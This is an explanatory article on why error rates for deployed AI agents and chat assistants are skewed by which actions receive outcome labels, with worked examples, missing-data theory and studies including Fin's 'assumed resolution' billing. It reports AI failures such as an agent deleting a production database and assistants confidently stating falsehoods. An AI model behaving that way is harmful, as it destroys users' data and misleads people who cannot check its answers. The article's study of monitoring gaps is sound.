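# Which agent actions get outcome labels, and how that skews reliability estimates

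## How an agent's action gets an outcome label, and what missing labels do to an error rate

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act outside the conversation, such as by running code, changing a database record, sending a message or issuing a refund. This is close to the definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents built on the company's Claude models. Much of the study counts tool calls, each of which is one request from the model to one tool. An action can be a single tool call or something larger, such as closing a support ticket. An error rate can use either unit, as long as it uses the same one throughout.

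The log records when each of those actions happened, which tool the agent used, and the tool's input and output. Logs can be incomplete, and an entry that no component wrote leaves no visible gap. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) addresses this problem. Even a complete log usually leaves out something its owner wants to know. For example, it shows that the agent refunded $40 at 14:02, but someone has to establish separately whether the company owed the customer $40.

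An outcome label records whether an action was a success or an error. The true error rate is the share of all actions, labelled or not, that were errors. On a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), every task comes with an answer key, so every attempt gets a label. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models five times on each task and could score every run. A deployed agent has no answer key, so its owner has labels for only some of its actions. An error rate computed from those labels can differ from the true rate, depending on how the labelled actions were picked.

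### Where labels come from

The labels that are easiest to get come from software checks, such as whether code compiles, a test suite passes, or a payment system accepts a transfer. How a check works determines whether successes or errors are more likely to get labels. An alarm that fires on crashes labels only errors, while a delivery confirmation labels only successes. A test suite that runs on every change labels both, but it labels a buggy change as a success when no test covers the bug.

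Few agents can be checked this quickly. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agents, and found that coding agents are a rare case where compilers and tests can verify the output. Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 42% used fixed rules, 52% used another model as a judge and 74% relied on people (respondents could name more than one method). Automatic labels can also be wrong. Earlier researchers found errors, including flawed answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 tasks that had passed verification.

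With human approval, a person accepts or refuses each action before the agent takes it. If the log's owner records every approval as a success, nearly every action gets a label, and successful actions almost always do. But the reviewer judged the proposal before there was a result, so any error the reviewer missed is recorded as a success. A refused action never runs, so nobody learns what it would have done, just as nobody learns what a defendant who was denied bail would have done if released.

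Complaints and reversals, by contrast, mostly record failures. A customer writes in because a refund went to the wrong card, and an engineer reverts a change because it broke the build. Hardly anyone writes in to report that a refund arrived. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied how 372 developers talked to a coding assistant inside Google. About 7% of the developers' messages expressed negative sentiment towards the previous answer, and about 1% expressed positive sentiment. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings covered 0.6% of turns. These signals measure how developers felt, and as Nam and colleagues point out, a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer or content with one that is subtly wrong.

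Some errors are also easier to notice than others. In July 2025 a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted an entire production database, one of the failures that Rabanser and colleagues recount, and an error of that size is hard to miss. A wrong digit in a postcode may sit in a customer's record for years. The labelling probability of errors, meaning the chance that an error gets a label, is therefore an average over errors that people almost always notice and errors that they rarely find.

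Users sometimes confirm successes too, but unevenly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and counts a session as a "verified success" only if there is hard evidence: passing tests, committed code or an explicit confirmation from the user. Among users whom a classifier rated intermediate or better at the task, 28–33% of sessions met that standard, while 91–92% looked at least partly successful. Some of the gap is half-finished work, and some is work that succeeded but left no proof. In sessions that produced code, people in management occupations had the highest verified rate of any group. Anthropic suggests that managers may direct an agent well, and that they may also be more likely to tell it when they have got what they wanted. If the second explanation is right, the same agent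 doing the same work gets more success labels from one kind of user than from another.

Other labels come from events in the world, sometimes long after the action. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues learns of its insurance agent's mistakes through financial losses or delays to a patient's approval. Errors are more likely to get this kind of label, because a loss goes into the accounts, whereas a correctly handled claim leaves nothing to record. When the awaited event is a good outcome, such as a purchase after an advertisement, successes get the label and failures leave no record. In both cases, someone who reads the log early will miss labels that haven't arrived yet.

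In an audit, someone selects actions and checks them. A random audit selects actions with known probabilities, regardless of how each action seems to have gone. If every action has the same chance of selection, errors and successes are equally likely to get a label. If auditors instead select actions that look suspicious, errors are more likely than successes to get a label, and this bias grows as the auditors get better at spotting errors. Two of the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* combine the approaches. A model scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

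Most actions may get no outcome label. An unlabeled action may have been correct, or it may have been an error that nobody noticed or that somebody noticed but didn't report. A common convention, called silence as success, counts every action without a complaint or correction as correct. This is convenient, but it labels actions as successes without evidence that they were correct.

### How uneven the chance of a check is

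Anthropic's autonomy study gives some idea of how much human attention varies between actions. The company had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls sampled from its public API, which outside developers use to build their own agents. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler.

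Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may bring more of the complex tasks. The second is a guess based on Claude Code, since Anthropic can't see how experienced users of the public API are. Both percentages are upper bounds. When staff checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was, for instance because the agent was moderating a message that a person had written.

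Human involvement also doesn't guarantee a label, since a person can be present and check nothing. If agents make the most errors on complex tasks, those errors are concentrated where fewer people are watching. As an illustration, if half the calls were simple with a 1% error rate, half were complex with a 10% error rate, and every involved human produced a correct label, the true error rate would be 5.5% and the rate among labelled calls would be about 4.9%. The twenty-point gap in involvement would, by itself, lower the estimate only modestly. Far larger distortions come from people reacting to the error itself.

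Interruptions look like that kind of reaction. In Claude Code, users can stop the agent while it is working. New users (around 10 sessions) do so in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. If interruptions were counted as errors, the measured error rate would nearly double as users gained experience. Anthropic interprets the increase as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users mostly approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in only about 20% of sessions, but this rises to over 40% by the 750th session. People who let the agent run this way step in when something needs redirecting. Experienced users may also be attempting harder work, which would require more human input.

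An interruption is not an error label in any case. The study had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements mid-task | 5% |

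The list is not exhaustive. Only its top row clearly includes wrong actions, and that row also includes cases where the user left something out of the instructions. If anything, a user who stops the agent because it has already helped enough is reporting a success.

### Three ways for a label to be missing

Statisticians classify missing data using terms that go back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which examines when an analyst may ignore the process that made the data go missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a short introduction to Rubin's classification, illustrates the three categories with a weighing scale. The same categories apply to an agent's log.

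Labels are missing completely at random if every action has the same chance of lacking one. For an agent, this could happen if a storage fault deleted a random tenth of the labels, regardless of what the actions were or how they turned out. The error rate calculated from the remaining labels would be less precise but still correct on average.

Labels are missing at random if, given what was recorded, whether a label is missing doesn't depend on the outcome. The name is confusing because the pattern can be deliberate. Suppose a company reviews every refund its agent issues above $500 and a random one in twenty of the rest. If 10% of 1,000 large refunds and 2% of 9,000 small ones are wrong, there are 280 errors in 10,000 refunds, a true rate of 2.8%. On average, the reviewers will find 109 errors in 1,450 labeled refunds, a rate of 7.5%. This pooled rate is much too high, but the rate within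 each size band is correct on average, so anyone who kept the refund amounts can correct the overall rate by weighting each band by its share of all refunds.

Labels are missing not at random if their absence still depends on the unseen outcome after accounting for everything recorded. For example, weights are missing not at random when a scale fails more often on heavy objects. The same can happen when an agent refuses two refund requests for the same amount, made on the same day by customers with the same history. One refusal is right and the other is wrong, and only the wrongly refused customer complains. Nothing logged before the complaint distinguishes the two cases, and the wrong refusal gets a label because it was wrong.

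*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) applied these categories to outcome labels and simulated them with 10,000 artificial patients and a model that was right 75% of the time. Measured accuracy stayed at 75% when half the labels were removed at random. It fell to 63% when hard-to-predict cases were more likely to keep their labels, and rose to 85% when easy cases were more likely to keep them. Weighting each labelled case by the inverse of its probability of being labelled brought both estimates back to 75%.

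They then let labelling depend on the patient's actual result. Measured accuracy stayed the same because this model was equally accurate on positive and negative patients. But the measured share of its positive predictions that were right was 61% or 86%, depending on which patients were more likely to have a label, when the true share was 75%. Weighting corrected this too, but only because Corbin and colleagues had set the labelling probabilities themselves. In an agent log, by contrast, labelling depends on the error itself, so missing labels bias the error rate directly, and nobody has recorded the probabilities needed to correct it.

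*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) provides a measured example, though its labels record the cause of a failure rather than whether one occurred. Of 3,939 known agent failures, 2,225 got a cause label, most of them from logged errors, evaluator records or fixed answer rules. One repair method rescued 16.8% of the labelled failures and 5.4% of the unlabelled ones. A developer who tested it only on the labelled failures would have seen a rescue rate about three times the rate on the unlabelled ones.

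### What the missing labels do to the arithmetic

Write E for the number of errors in the log and S for the number of successes. Let a be the labelling probability of errors and b the labelling probability of successes. On average, the log will then hold E × a labelled errors and S × b labelled successes. Divide one by the other:

labelled errors / labelled successes = (E / S) × (a / b)

Errors divided by successes are the odds of an error, and a / b is the labelling ratio. So:

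**odds of error among labelled actions = true odds of error × labelling ratio**

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, give the same relation for ratings of chat assistants. Thumbs-down divided by thumbs-up equals the true odds of an unsatisfactory answer, multiplied by the ratio of dissatisfied users' probability of rating to satisfied users' probability. This assumes that the labels are correct. Under that assumption, if labels are missing completely at random, the ratio of probabilities is 1 and the observed odds equal the true odds.

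Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 400 of them are errors, so its true error rate is 4%. People notice and report 30% of the errors, and 5% of the successes get some kind of confirmation.

| | Errors | Successes | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Labelling probability | 30% | 5% | |
| With a label | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Without a label | 280 | 9,120 | 9,400 |

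The true odds of an error are 400 to 9,600, or 1 to 24. An error is six times as likely as a correct action to get a label (30% versus 5%), so the odds of an error among labelled actions are 6 to 24, or 1 to 4, which is an error rate of 20%.

Two easy ways to calculate an error rate from this log give wrong answers, even when the arithmetic is correct. The labelled-only rate divides the 120 labelled errors by the 600 labelled actions and gives 20%, five times the true rate. The silence-as-success rate divides the same 120 errors by all 10,000 actions and gives 1.2%, less than a third of the true rate.

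The silence-as-success rate is the true error rate times the labelling probability of errors, here 4% × 30% = 1.2%. It therefore changes whenever people's attention changes. Suppose the company puts a "report a problem" button where customers can find it, and the share of errors that people notice and report rises from 30% to 60%. The agent still makes 400 errors in 10,000 actions, but the log now contains 240 labelled errors, so the silence-as-success rate doubles to 2.4% and the labelled-only rate rises to 33%. A change in labelling can also hide an increase in errors, which is more dangerous. If the true error rate doubled to 8% while the labelling probability of errors fell to 15%, the silence-as-success rate would stay at 1.2%.

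The labelled-only rate also depends on how often successes get labels. If the product team starts asking customers whether their problem is solved, and confirmed successes rise from 5% to 20%, the labelled-only rate drops from 20% to 5.9%, again without any change in the agent. The silence-as-success rate stays at 1.2%.

If every complaint is justified, counting silence as success can only understate the error rate. But if customers also complained about 1% of the 9,600 correct actions, those 96 mistaken complaints would raise the measured error rate from 1.2% to about 2.2%. This is closer to the true 4%, but only because the mistaken complaints happen to offset some of the missing ones.

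It is tempting to think that a careful enough analyst could work backwards from the 120 and the 480. The counts alone don't allow it. Each row below describes a different agent with a different public, and every one of them produces, on average, 120 labelled errors and 480 labelled successes in 10,000 actions:

| True error rate | Labelling probability of errors | Labelling probability of successes | Labelling ratio |
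|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 80% | 4.9% | 16.4 |
| 4% | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| 20% | 6% | 6% | 1 |
| 40% | 3% | 8% | 0.375 |

Morandi and Viswanathan describe the problem as two equations in three unknowns. The analyst has two counts from the log but needs to find the true error rate and both labelling probabilities. Collecting more labels through the same channels doesn't help, since a log ten times as long would only give a more precise estimate of the 20%. The analyst needs information from outside those channels, either a defensible value for the labelling ratio or a random audit, where the auditor chooses the labelling probabilities and so knows them.

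## Chat assistants: failures that users do not report

The owner of a chat assistant can get such outside information by having someone read the conversations that drew no complaint. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, did this for 100,000 conversations, using language models as the readers. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the failure rates below are out of date. The finding that users rarely objected may be less dated, since it depends on people as well as on models.

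### What the models found in 100,000 conversations

Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 first tagged each conversation with signals, such as a factual error, false confidence or a correction from the user. A model then used these tags to sort the conversations. A failure was visible if the user noticed it and reacted, for example by correcting the assistant, showing frustration or restating the request. It was invisible if the answer was wrong, off-target or inadequate and the user didn't react. Conversations with both kinds of failure counted as mixed.

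| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Total | 62,557 | 100% |

A monitor that counted only the visible failures and treated silence as success would report a failure rate of 7.6%, or 13.2% if it also counted the mixed conversations. The annotators' figure is 62.6%, so the probability that an error gets labelled is about 12%, or 21% with the mixed conversations included.

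Three kinds of invisible failure were by far the most common. In one, which Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the assistant states something false without hedging and the user accepts it. For example, a user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the assistant answered Baltimore. Asked for numbers, it gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. When the user asked again which city had the most homicides, it said Chicago. The user never complained, even though the assistant didn't mention the contradiction.

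In a silent mismatch, the assistant gives a plausible answer to a question that the user didn't ask. In a similar case, a teacher wanted 75 words of directions for a colleague running the first meeting of a school's professional learning group. The assistant wrote generic advice about welcoming members and breaking the ice, went over the word limit, and didn't ask which subject or age group the teachers taught.

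A walkaway is a conversation that the user leaves with the problem unsolved. For example, a user might ask why a script crashes, get a list of ten possible causes and never write again. Rarer kinds of unreported failure include conversations that drift off topic, loops in which the assistant keeps giving the same answer, and partial recoveries, in which the assistant fixes only part of the problem.

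The walkaway was the most common kind of unreported failure, and it is also the hardest to confirm. Under their instructions, annotators look for an unresolved goal and no further message from the user. But users also stop writing when they have found the answer, so annotators can distinguish the two cases only by their opinion of the last answer.

### How far to trust the 79%

Potts and Sudhof report agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. For the type of failure, kappa was 0.84 when the second stage worked from only the tags, 0.62 from only the transcript, and 0.77 from both. For the walkaway, the figures were 0.81, 0.16 and 0.59. Much of the agreement therefore comes from sharing a set of tags, and the tags themselves are uncertain. Kappa averaged 0.58 for tags about the user's behavior and 0.47 for tags about the assistant's, so it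 seems easier to agree that a user complained than that an answer deserved a complaint.

Agreement is also weak evidence that the standard is sensible. According to the annotators' instructions, "no failure" usually goes with an overall quality of "good", so an answer that did its job with a manageable flaw could count as a failure. The user who asked about gun murders ended up with the right city, but the annotation still records a failure.

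An earlier version of the study used a narrower test, a tag for failing to meet the user's goal, and left out conversations that began with an unusable request. By that test, 18% of the remaining 168,563 WildChat conversations failed, and users reacted visibly in 22% of those failures, compared with 21% in the newer version. The failure rate more than tripled with the change in method, so the share of failures that drew a reaction is clearly the more stable figure. The two versions don't independently confirm it, though, because they come from the same researchers and the same collection.

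Reversing the finding would also take many false alarms. If half of the 49,368 invisible failures were actually good answers, users would still have reacted to only 35% of the real failures. About 73% of the invisible failures would have to be mislabeled for users to have reacted to half of the real ones.

A bigger qualification is that about 63% of the conversations have only one message from the user. A user who reads a bad answer and closes the window never sends a message that could object to it, so the failure is invisible almost by definition. Among conversations with several turns, the invisible share of failures falls to 50%. If every failure in a single-turn conversation was invisible, those conversations account for about 58% of all failures.

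A monitor that relies on what users write next then labels about half of the errors in longer conversations and none in single-turn ones. Corbin and colleagues' method weights the labelled cases, so it can't work for single-turn conversations, which have none. The owner would have to assume that these conversations fail as often as longer ones, or check some of them directly.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and broken code is easy to spot, and silent mismatches with creative writing. An owner who ranked subjects by complaints could conclude that the assistant was worst at programming, when programmers were just better at noticing its failures.

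### The same prompts with newer models

To see whether the pattern would last, Potts and Sudhof sent the user prompts from 2,000 single-turn conversations to four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They annotated the new answers the same way as the originals. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

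The drop in failures is informative, although Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 helped grade their own answers. That the remaining failures were still invisible is much weaker evidence, because the original users never saw the new answers and so could not have objected to them.

Between the original answers and Sonnet's, the share of conversations tagged as stalled fell from 8.3% to 0.4%, while the share of answers tagged as resting on an unstated assumption fell only from 15.8% to 10.0%. Users are more likely to notice a stalled conversation than an unstated assumption. If the obvious failures disappear first, complaints will fall faster than failures, and an error rate based on complaints will exaggerate the improvement.

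### Dislikes, repeats and rephrasings

Many chat products have like and dislike buttons, and a click on one of them is about as clear a label as a user can give. Clicks are also very rare. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, searched 40,000 sessions with a mainstream Chinese assistant for six signs of dissatisfaction:

| Sign | How the search found it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request | Wording very close to the previous request | 10,337 |
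| Rephrased request | Wording very close to the previous request | 4,773 |
| Skimming | A new message too soon for the user to have read the answer | 756 |
| Complaint | Set phrases | 199 |
| Dismissal | Set phrases | 187 |
| Dislike | A click on the button | 65 |

The failure rate is 0.16% if only dislikes count as failures, but it could be as high as 41% if all six signs count and no session contained more than one. The choice of signs can therefore change the measured failure rate by a factor of up to about 250 for the same assistant in the same sessions.

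More than nine in ten of these cases are repeated or rephrased requests, which are ambiguous. A user may repeat a request because the answer was bad, because the first request was badly worded, or because they want a second poem. Skimming is ambiguous too. The rule flags a message that arrives within 30 seconds and within 0.15 seconds per character of the answer, so it also catches users who found what they needed in the first line. Hong and colleagues had a language model check the matches, which should remove some of the false ones, but its judgments about users' reasons are still guesses.

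The rules also have a selection problem, because the threshold for skimming was tuned on what users did around explicit dislikes. Only a tiny minority of users click the dislike button, and others may show dissatisfaction differently or not at all.

Even when a user complains, the log often doesn't record whether they were satisfied with the assistant's attempt to fix the problem. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor attempt.

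How often users appear to give feedback depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset whose creators found feedback in 3.9% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations turn by turn and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. Their sample was small and made up of longer conversations, and they defined feedback broadly. For example, they counted a request to label the y-axis of a plot as negative feedback because it implies that the first plot wasn't good enough, but the request could equally be the next step in the work.

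Automatic detection also introduces errors. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in fully annotated conversations, it found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Newer models may do better, but an owner who uses a model to count feedback needs to know both rates for that model.

Positive feedback was rare in these conversations, and Liu and colleagues found that some of it praised the assistant for complying with requests it should have refused. If the owner counts harmful compliance as an error, that praise labels an error as a success.

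Indirect signals are better for helping an owner decide where to look. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used its models to search for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and the assistant supplied code that deleted entire rows. The mistake came to light only after the user ran the macro and lost all the data.

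A search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens can miss most violations, even if violations are twice as common in those conversations as in the rest. Suppose that mood worsens in one conversation in ten. The search would then find about 18% of the conversations with violations and miss the other 82%. An owner who reviewed only the selected conversations would find many problems to fix but would overestimate the overall violation rate by about 80%.

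Having a model judge every conversation avoids that selection, but the judge may miss what bothers users. Hong and colleagues had 26 models judge 1,000 answers that users had received well and 1,000 that they had received badly. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good answers but only 62% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised 12% of the bad ones. Hong and colleagues think the models overlook faults such as wordiness and insensitivity, which annoy users but don't make an answer false. A model they trained on likes and dislikes recognised 72% of the bad answers, though this training also teaches it the preferences of the few people who click. An owner can correct for a judge's mistakes only after measuring them against trustworthy labels.

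### Why users stay silent

Users report a failure only if they notice it and think it worth mentioning. The probability that an error gets labelled is therefore the probability that a user notices it times the probability that the user then reports it. If users notice 30% of errors and report 40% of those, 12% of errors get a label. A better feedback button can raise only the reporting rate, so even if users reported every error they noticed, 70% of all errors would still go unlabelled.

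Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of them experienced with chat assistants on complex tasks, about how they deal with bad answers. They identified four barriers to good feedback. A user may give up on steering the assistant back after it drifts from the goal, or find that checking an answer takes too much effort. A user may also notice that something is wrong but be unable to put it into words, or write only "try again" because a useful correction would need more detail than they want to type.

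Most of these users had noticed the problem, but instead of explaining it they did something easier. They sent the request again, started a new chat, tried another company's model or finished the work themselves. Some of the five less experienced users hadn't known that they could give feedback. In these cases the user knew about the failure, but the difficulty of checking an answer can also stop people from finding a failure in the first place. One participant looked only at the high-level structure of an answer and called this "more of a gut check".

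Sharma and colleagues then built a chat interface with features such as comments attached to particular passages and a side panel with clarifying questions. Twenty people used both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT for writing tasks, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with the new one. The probability that a user labels a failure therefore depends partly on the interface's design. But the tasks drew on the participants' own experiences, so they could spot errors more easily than someone asking about an unfamiliar illness could.

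Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice when an assistant is unreliable. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student, and the researchers recorded how many switched to its answer.

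The second experiment, with 128 other students, was the same except that nobody revealed the correct answers. Because the two groups took part at different times, a third experiment randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. It also made the last question harder to get wrong by having the assistant argue against the correct answer the student had been most confident about. Students' confidence in those answers averaged 95%.

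| Students who adopted the assistant's final answer | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

When students got feedback, they learned to distrust the assistant that had misled them, although most still followed it in the first experiment. The assistant's record made no detectable difference without feedback. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row is small enough to be due to chance.

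These experiments exaggerate the danger in some ways, because ordinary assistants aren't wrong every time and don't usually have instructions to defend a false answer. People can also catch some errors on subjects where they have firm views, which fits the higher rate of visible failures in software development. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, when students without feedback started out confident and disagreed with the assistant, they adopted 81% of the true answers it urged on them and 48% of the false ones.

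Most real questions give users less evidence for judging the answer. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually consult an assistant about things they don't already know. The users who most need an answer are therefore often the least able to label it. Financial or dietary advice may also take years to prove wrong, a failed job application has many possible causes, and nothing may ever settle a question about a family quarrel.

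Some unreported failures will still get a label. The annotators' definition of an invisible failure includes conversations in which the user thanks the assistant for a wrong answer. If the owner records those thanks as confirmation, the error enters the log as a success. The formula linking the labelled odds to the true odds assumes that every label is correct, so it couldn't recover the true error rate from such a log even if the labelling ratio were known.

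## Customer-service agents: silence counted as a resolved case

Some companies that sell customer-service agents charge by the resolved case, so they need a rule for deciding when a case is resolved, even if the customer never says whether the problem was solved. One such agent, Fin, answers support questions by chat, email and phone. Its maker, Intercom, renamed itself Fin in May 2026, according to *Intercom Rebrands to Fin as AI Agent Becomes the Core Business* (Fisher, 2026). The company's help-desk software is still called Intercom, and this section uses that name for the company too, to avoid confusing it with the agent. When Salesforce (2026) announced in September that it had bought the company, it said that Fin had more than 30,000 business customers and an average resolution rate of 76%.

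### How a conversation becomes a resolution

Intercom counts two kinds of resolution, according to Sher's help-centre page *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. In a confirmed resolution, the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. The instructions for using Fin with other companies' help desks give a waiting period of 24 hours.

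Intercom charges the business $0.99 for either kind of resolution, at most once per conversation. The business pays nothing if the customer asks for a person, or if Fin detects frustration and passes the conversation to staff. If a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, Intercom assumes a resolution and charges the business.

Intercom doesn't count a customer's silence as a resolution if Fin has only returned a greeting or if its last message was a clarifying question. An assumed resolution therefore requires an answer, but the answer doesn't have to be correct. Some businesses have Fin collect details before staff take over. If a customer asks for help but doesn't supply those details, Intercom still records a resolution and charges for it.

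If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the resolution and its charge, even in a later billing period. This correction has no stated deadline, but it requires the customer to return to that conversation.

*Building a 1st Time Right Metric* (Scott, 2026), a post on Intercom's customer forum, gives one business's figures for about 4,500 cases that Fin had closed. Roughly 900 customers (20%) had confirmed that the answer helped, and the other 3,600 (80%) had said nothing, so their cases were assumed to be resolved. Even if every confirmation was right, the number of solved cases could be anywhere from 900 to 4,500.

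Other vendors ask for a little more evidence. Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation. If the model judges that the agent met the request, Zendesk records a "verified resolution" (its term since May 2026), which counts against the business's paid allowance. Otherwise, it records a "contained resolution", which doesn't. SparrowDesk (2026) uses Intercom's terms, but counts a thank-you as confirmation only if no further messages follow within 24 hours.

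Zendesk's model can catch an answer to the wrong question, but it may miss a false answer that reads well. Hong and colleagues tested model judges, and even the best one missed many bad answers. Zendesk also runs the check that determines how much it bills its customers.

### Four customers and their labels

Suppose a clothing shop uses Fin. One customer asks how to print a returns label, follows the instructions and closes the window. Another asks why a discount code fails, gets a list of general causes and gives up. A third gets the same list, closes the chat and phones the shop the next day. A fourth asks how long they have to return a coat, and Fin tells them 60 days when the shop allows 30. The customer writes "Ok thanks" and sends the coat back on day 45, but the shop refuses it.

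| Customer | What Fin's log shows | Label | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Silence | Assumed resolution | Success |
| Gives up | Silence | Assumed resolution | Error |
| Phones the next day | Silence | Assumed resolution | Error |
| Acts on a wrong answer | "Ok thanks" | Confirmed resolution | Error |

Intercom would record four resolutions and charge $3.96, although Fin had solved only one problem. The only customer who explicitly confirmed a resolution had received a wrong answer. If the customer with the coat reopened the chat to complain, Intercom would remove that resolution, but if they sent the shop an angry email instead, it would still count.

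Zendesk's model might detect that the list of causes didn't solve the discount problem. It would be less likely to detect the false returns deadline unless it also had access to the shop's policy.

When agents take actions, customers can confirm an error in another way. In the forum discussion *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), one participant pointed out that a customer may leave happy after Fin promises a refund, whether or not the refund went through. The participant suggested comparing such conversations with the payment system's records. This check could label successes as well as errors, and it wouldn't depend on the customer noticing anything.

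The rule can also miss successes. A customer who receives a correct answer but dislikes it may ask to speak to a person, and Intercom then records no resolution.

### How the rate rose from 33% to 50%

A resolution rate also depends on which conversations are in the denominator, and Intercom changed its denominator in mid-2026. Sher explains the change in *Update to Fin performance metrics* using a hypothetical business with 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750 of them, had an opportunity to answer in 500 and resolved 250.

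| Measure | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement rate | 750 / 1,000 = 75% | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
| Resolution rate | 250 / 750 = 33% | 250 / 500 = 50% |
| Automation rate | 250 / 1,000 = 25% | 250 / 1,000 = 25% |

The agent did the same work under both definitions, but the new one leaves out 250 conversations that Intercom calls "constrained". In some, the business had told Fin to pass the topic to staff. In others, the customer asked for a person before asking a question, or said only "Hi".

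Intercom says it made the change because these conversations distorted both the involvement rate and the resolution rate, making it harder to see how well Fin performed and what to improve. This is a fair reason for a measure of answer quality, since an agent that had no chance to answer hasn't given a bad answer. Intercom let businesses switch between the old and new figures on its standard dashboards until August 3, and the change didn't affect their bills.

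But the new rate depends heavily on which questions a business lets Fin answer. Suppose 100 of the 500 conversations concern damaged parcels, and Fin resolves only 10 of them. If the business sends those conversations straight to staff, Fin resolves 240 of the remaining 400, and its resolution rate rises from 50% to 60%. The automation rate falls from 25% to 24%, because staff now handle the 10 cases that Fin used to resolve.

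Salesforce advertised the 76% average two months after the change, without giving the denominator. Whether it can be compared with an older figure depends on whether both exclude constrained conversations. Both definitions count the same conversations as resolved. If half of the 250 resolutions in Sher's example came from customers who had given up, the share of answered conversations that Fin actually resolved would be 25% instead of 50%.

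### Objections from businesses that use Fin

*Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), the longest complaint on Intercom's forum, concerns staff who correct Fin. bosbeest works for a company that supplies photo equipment to theme parks and museums, where visitors queue and the venue loses money when the equipment fails. If Fin gave a wrong answer, the support staff would step in before the customer asked for a person, and Intercom would count the conversation as resolved by Fin and charge for it. The company could avoid the charge only by letting the customer try the wrong steps first.

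When someone who knows the product corrects the agent, the correction is a good error label, but Intercom's rule counts the conversation as a success. According to bosbeest, Intercom chose this rule because a business could otherwise avoid paying by stepping in after every correct answer. Another participant suggested letting staff cancel a resolution and investigating accounts that did so unusually often.

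Intercom's support engineers first recommended better documentation and more detailed instructions for Fin. One engineer later suggested switching Fin off during outages and agreed that a business shouldn't be penalised for stepping in. At a company event on May 21, 2025, Intercom announced that a reply from staff would cancel the resolution and the charge. Within two weeks it withdrew the statement, calling it a mistake. Under the current rule, a conversation still counts as resolved if staff take over or close it after Fin has answered, unless the customer asked for more help or Fin had escalated it.

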